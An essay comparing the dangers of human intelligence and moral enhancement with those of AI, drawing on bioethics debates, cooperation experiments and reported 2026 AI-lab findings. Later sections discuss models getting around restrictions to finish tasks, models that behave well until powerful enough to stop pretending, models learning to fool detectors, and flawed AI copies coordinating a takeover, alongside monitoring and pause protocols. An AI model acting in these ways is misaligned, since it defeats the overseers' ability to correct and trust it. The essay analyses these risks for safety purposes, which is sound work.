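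5. So scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the danger until effective moral enhancement exists.

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011), the philosopher John Harris disputes the first step. In December 2009, a passenger called Jasper Schuringa overpowered a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, probably saving all of them within minutes. Vaccines against smallpox and polio have saved millions of people.

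Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that Schuringa could save a planeload of people only because someone else had put them in danger. Most drivers could kill several pedestrians on any day, but few ever get the chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

This reply seems right about killing. Harris has a better point, taken from the astronomer Martin Rees, that one incompetent person with powerful technology could do as much damage as a wicked one. Moral enhancement wouldn't help much with that, but cognitive enhancement might. Persson and Savulescu accept that incompetence matters too. They say that moral enhancement is necessary, but never claimed it would be enough.

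Harris also objects to waiting because people die every day from diseases that faster science might cure. He thinks education and knowledge are the only kinds of moral enhancement that have worked so far. He quotes a related criticism from Fenton's *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), that it is hard not to read Persson and Savulescu as wanting to slow science down until people understand moral enhancement better. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, add that slowing science would also delay moral enhancement.

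Persson and Savulescu deny that they want to delay anything. They ask why society can't pursue both kinds of enhancement and use the first to help discover the second. But they have come to think that technological progress has been bad overall since the middle of the twentieth century, for as long as people can't handle it responsibly. Around that time, states acquired weapons that could cause what Persson and Savulescu call "Ultimate Harm", making worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

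Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI. Strong enhancement might at first add a few thousand brilliant people a year, some of them malicious. A capable AI model without safeguards could give expert help to anyone with an internet connection, including malicious people who aren't clever.

Moral enhancement, the proposed remedy, could itself concentrate power. Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that it should be compulsory if safe and effective. A government with the authority to change its citizens' motives could do more to them than an enhanced elite could.

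Persson and Savulescu also defend an imaginary "God Machine" in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), a computer that predicts people's decisions and stops them from committing atrocities. They argue that people would keep extensive freedom under it. In *Moral Blindness* (2016), Harris questions whether anything that removes the chance to choose to be good can count as moral enhancement. A more practical objection is that whoever could edit the machine's list of atrocities would have more power than any ruler in history.

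People with better motives might not treat everyone better, either. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that increasing empathy may improve behaviour towards a person's own group while making retaliation against outsiders harsher. If an elite were enhanced in this way, the added empathy might mainly benefit its own members.

### Cleverer people who are no wiser

Benson-Tilsen makes a similar objection to his own proposal with a thought experiment. A three-year-old who suddenly had an adult's strength would be fairly safe to be around only if the child also had an adult's self-control. Raising IQ might be like giving the child only the strength, because it makes people more capable without necessarily making them more sensible.

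One reader considered this the strongest argument against enhancement. Companies can select for IQ because psychologists can measure it, but no equivalent test exists for wisdom, so nobody can find the genes associated with it. However, the reader suspected that wisdom may be easier to teach than other forms of intelligence.

The first people to use enhancement might also be unusually willing to break rules. Parents who ignored widespread warnings might be overconfident or unscrupulous, and might raise their children to be the same. If other people persecuted those children for being enhanced, the children might become antisocial. These parents don't sound much like today's customers for embryo screening, who mostly want to avoid disease. The description more plausibly fits the first parents to try a strong method that most countries had banned.

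Some enhanced people might also join AI companies, and a close-knit early cohort might share the same mistakes. Both dangers are worse if high intelligence does little for "strategic competence". One of Benson-Tilsen's readers infers that it does little from how few very intelligent people work on AI risk. The reader also mentions how long it took anyone to write down obvious strategic arguments about AI, and fears that enhancement could create harder strategic problems without producing people who could solve them.

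That evidence isn't conclusive, because a brilliant mathematician who ignores AI risk may prefer mathematics or think the risk is small. Benson-Tilsen responds that the doubt makes it more important to raise enhanced children well and in a healthy intellectual culture. If the reader is right, though, poor strategic judgement would make a genius less likely to take over the world as well as less likely to save it.

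### Whether intelligent people cooperate more

More intelligent people cooperate more in some experiments. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied 792 university students. In the main sessions, the students took a reasoning test and came back two days later to play a game for money. Each played only with people of similar ability, and hardly any guessed how the researchers had formed the groups.

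The game was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. These are the points for each outcome:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 each | Player gets 12, partner gets 50 |
| Player defects | Player gets 50, partner gets 12 | 25 each |

After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Defecting against a cooperative partner gained 2 points immediately, but if the partner then stopped cooperating, the defector earned 23 fewer points in every later round.

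Both groups cooperated at similar rates in the first few matches. The more intelligent group then learned to cooperate 80% to 90% of the time, while the other group stayed at about 40%. Much of the difference came from lapses, as less intelligent players more often defected just after both had cooperated. In sessions that mixed abilities, cooperation rose over time and earnings converged, so there was little sign that the more intelligent players were exploiting the others.

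The more intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them and at sticking to it, but they weren't obviously kinder. Proto and colleagues asked everyone whether they cooperated because it felt right, and the two groups gave similar answers. When the chance of another round was only 50%, cooperation was usually low in both groups. After a partner defected, the more intelligent players were at least as ready to retaliate as the others.

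People also cooperate less reliably when they know how intelligent their partner is. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less intelligent partners. In a second game, players had to coordinate but preferred different outcomes. The more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred when the payoffs were fairly equal, but gave way when the payoffs were more unequal.

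Enhanced people would often know who else was enhanced. If they behaved like these students, they might cooperate very well with each other and distrust everyone else, which would help a ruling class keep power. A game played for about £20 is weak evidence about politics, and none of the players had anything like an extra 50 IQ points. But the results give little reason to expect that intelligence by itself would make people share power with those who have nothing to offer them.

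### What AI companies found in 2026

Companies have already found misaligned behaviour in AI systems. In August 2026 Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI had just announced a two-week pause in some of its training. Anthropic told Axios that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

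Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced new security rules along with the pause, after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that a significant number of the company's workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure environments, and that safety and alignment work had priority. A model might get around a restriction simply to finish a task, so these precautions don't show that any model has hostile aims. But a model that ignores limits whenever they are inconvenient would be dangerous even if it had no selfish aims.

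Engineers can sometimes correct bad behaviour quickly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten problems to fix in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The problems included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each problem, five agents worked for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a model for about half an hour, and received a score for how far it had moved the model from its original behaviour towards perfect behaviour.

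Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that AI agents' best methods reduced all ten alignment problems, including on tests the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the best method closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

That comparison favours the agents because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop their ideas and couldn't revise them after seeing results, whereas each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150. More importantly, Chen and colleagues chose problems that existing tests could measure, and a model that behaved well until it had enough power to stop pretending would pass most such tests.

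*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents doing safety research could persuade a company that a dangerous model was safe, even if none of them meant to deceive anyone. One reason is that the agents share training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten reviewers each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a flaw. All ten will miss it one time in ten billion if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies with the same blind spot. The paper accepts that human researchers share biases too.

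### Which would be easier to inspect and correct

Enhanced people would probably have better starting values than AI, but AI is much easier to examine and change. Engineers can pause a model, restore an earlier version, train copies of it differently, or alter the internal settings linked to an unwanted behaviour. They can also read some of its internal activity. OpenAI's monitoring checks this activity at every token a model produces, according to Help Net Security. In work published on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, researchers have trained models to report behaviours learned in earlier training.

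None of this is fully reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Fortune reports research showing that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Beren, who is optimistic about monitoring, concedes that when bad behaviour disappears after retraining, the model may have either improved or learned to fool the detector.

The tools for examining and correcting aims are far worse for people than for AI. Brain scanners can recover a few words or images in simple experiments, but they can't detect a plot, and the person always knows about the scan. Nobody can restore an earlier version of a person's mind. Neuroscience may improve before enhanced children grow up, but Beren argues that sufficiently advanced tools would also make it possible to build AI by emulating brains.

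Correcting people is also much harder to justify than correcting AI. Beren asks what society should do if a tenth of one generation turned out to be extremely intelligent sociopaths plotting to take over. Executing them, locking them up for life or forcibly changing their brains would be monstrous, while few people object to retraining an AI system.

On the other hand, societies have always had to deal with people whose minds they couldn't inspect, so they punish crimes, hold elections and split authority between people who distrust each other. These methods work tolerably well when nobody is far stronger than everyone else, so they might work on a moderately enhanced minority that didn't control the police.

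The ease of correcting AI makes it safer, but it can also help someone concentrate power. An engineer who can remove a model's bad aims can also make it loyal to one person. A dictator can't retrain a thousand enhanced scientists overnight, which protects everyone else, but it also means nobody can fix the scientists who turn out cruel. AI's advantage here therefore depends on the people who correct it and the checks on them.

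### One bad person or a thousand bad copies

Each enhanced person would separately need to have good values. Beren estimates that a trillion dollars a year would pay for about ten million enhanced people if each cost $100,000 to produce. By contrast, a company that successfully aligned one AI model could copy it as often as it liked.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that any enhanced person turns out ruthless, and a 1% chance that an AI model has an equally bad hidden flaw. The expected number of ruthless minds in a thousand is ten in both cases, but the risks are very different:

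| | A thousand enhanced people | A thousand copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that none are ruthless | About 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that at least half are ruthless | Practically zero | 1% |

A thousand separate people are more dangerous than a thousand copies of one AI if a single ruthless mind can cause a catastrophe alone, as Persson and Savulescu fear, but the copies are more dangerous if the threat is a takeover that needs hundreds of collaborators. If ten of the thousand people were ruthless, they would have to find each other, agree on a leader and avoid the other 990, some of whom would be just as clever and would report them, whereas flawed copies could all be working towards the same end from the start.

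Real cases would be less extreme. Enhanced people who shared a clinic, a school or an ideology might go wrong in the same way, and copies of a model can behave differently when given different tasks. Good individuals can also form a bad organisation. One study summarised by Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

### How much time there would be to notice

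AI researchers can learn from mistakes far faster than anyone could with enhanced people. In the 20 years a child takes to grow up, a laboratory could run about 350,000 half-hour training experiments like Chen and colleagues', one after another, on a single machine. Testing whether a set of genes made people callous would produce one result in the same period, and researchers would need a very good reason to try it on a child.

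But mistakes with AI could also spread faster. A company can give a flawed model to millions of users in a day, and a model that misbehaves may do a lot of damage before anyone understands what is happening. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, they have to pause the training run or test.

Enhanced children would give much longer warning than AI. Beren concedes that after the first of them were born, society would have 10 to 20 years to study how they were turning out and prepare for their adulthood. Parents and teachers would notice many of the cruel ones, though probably not the best liars, and clinics could stop using a method that seemed to produce cruel children. The children already born would still grow up, but their number would be limited, and none could copy themselves.
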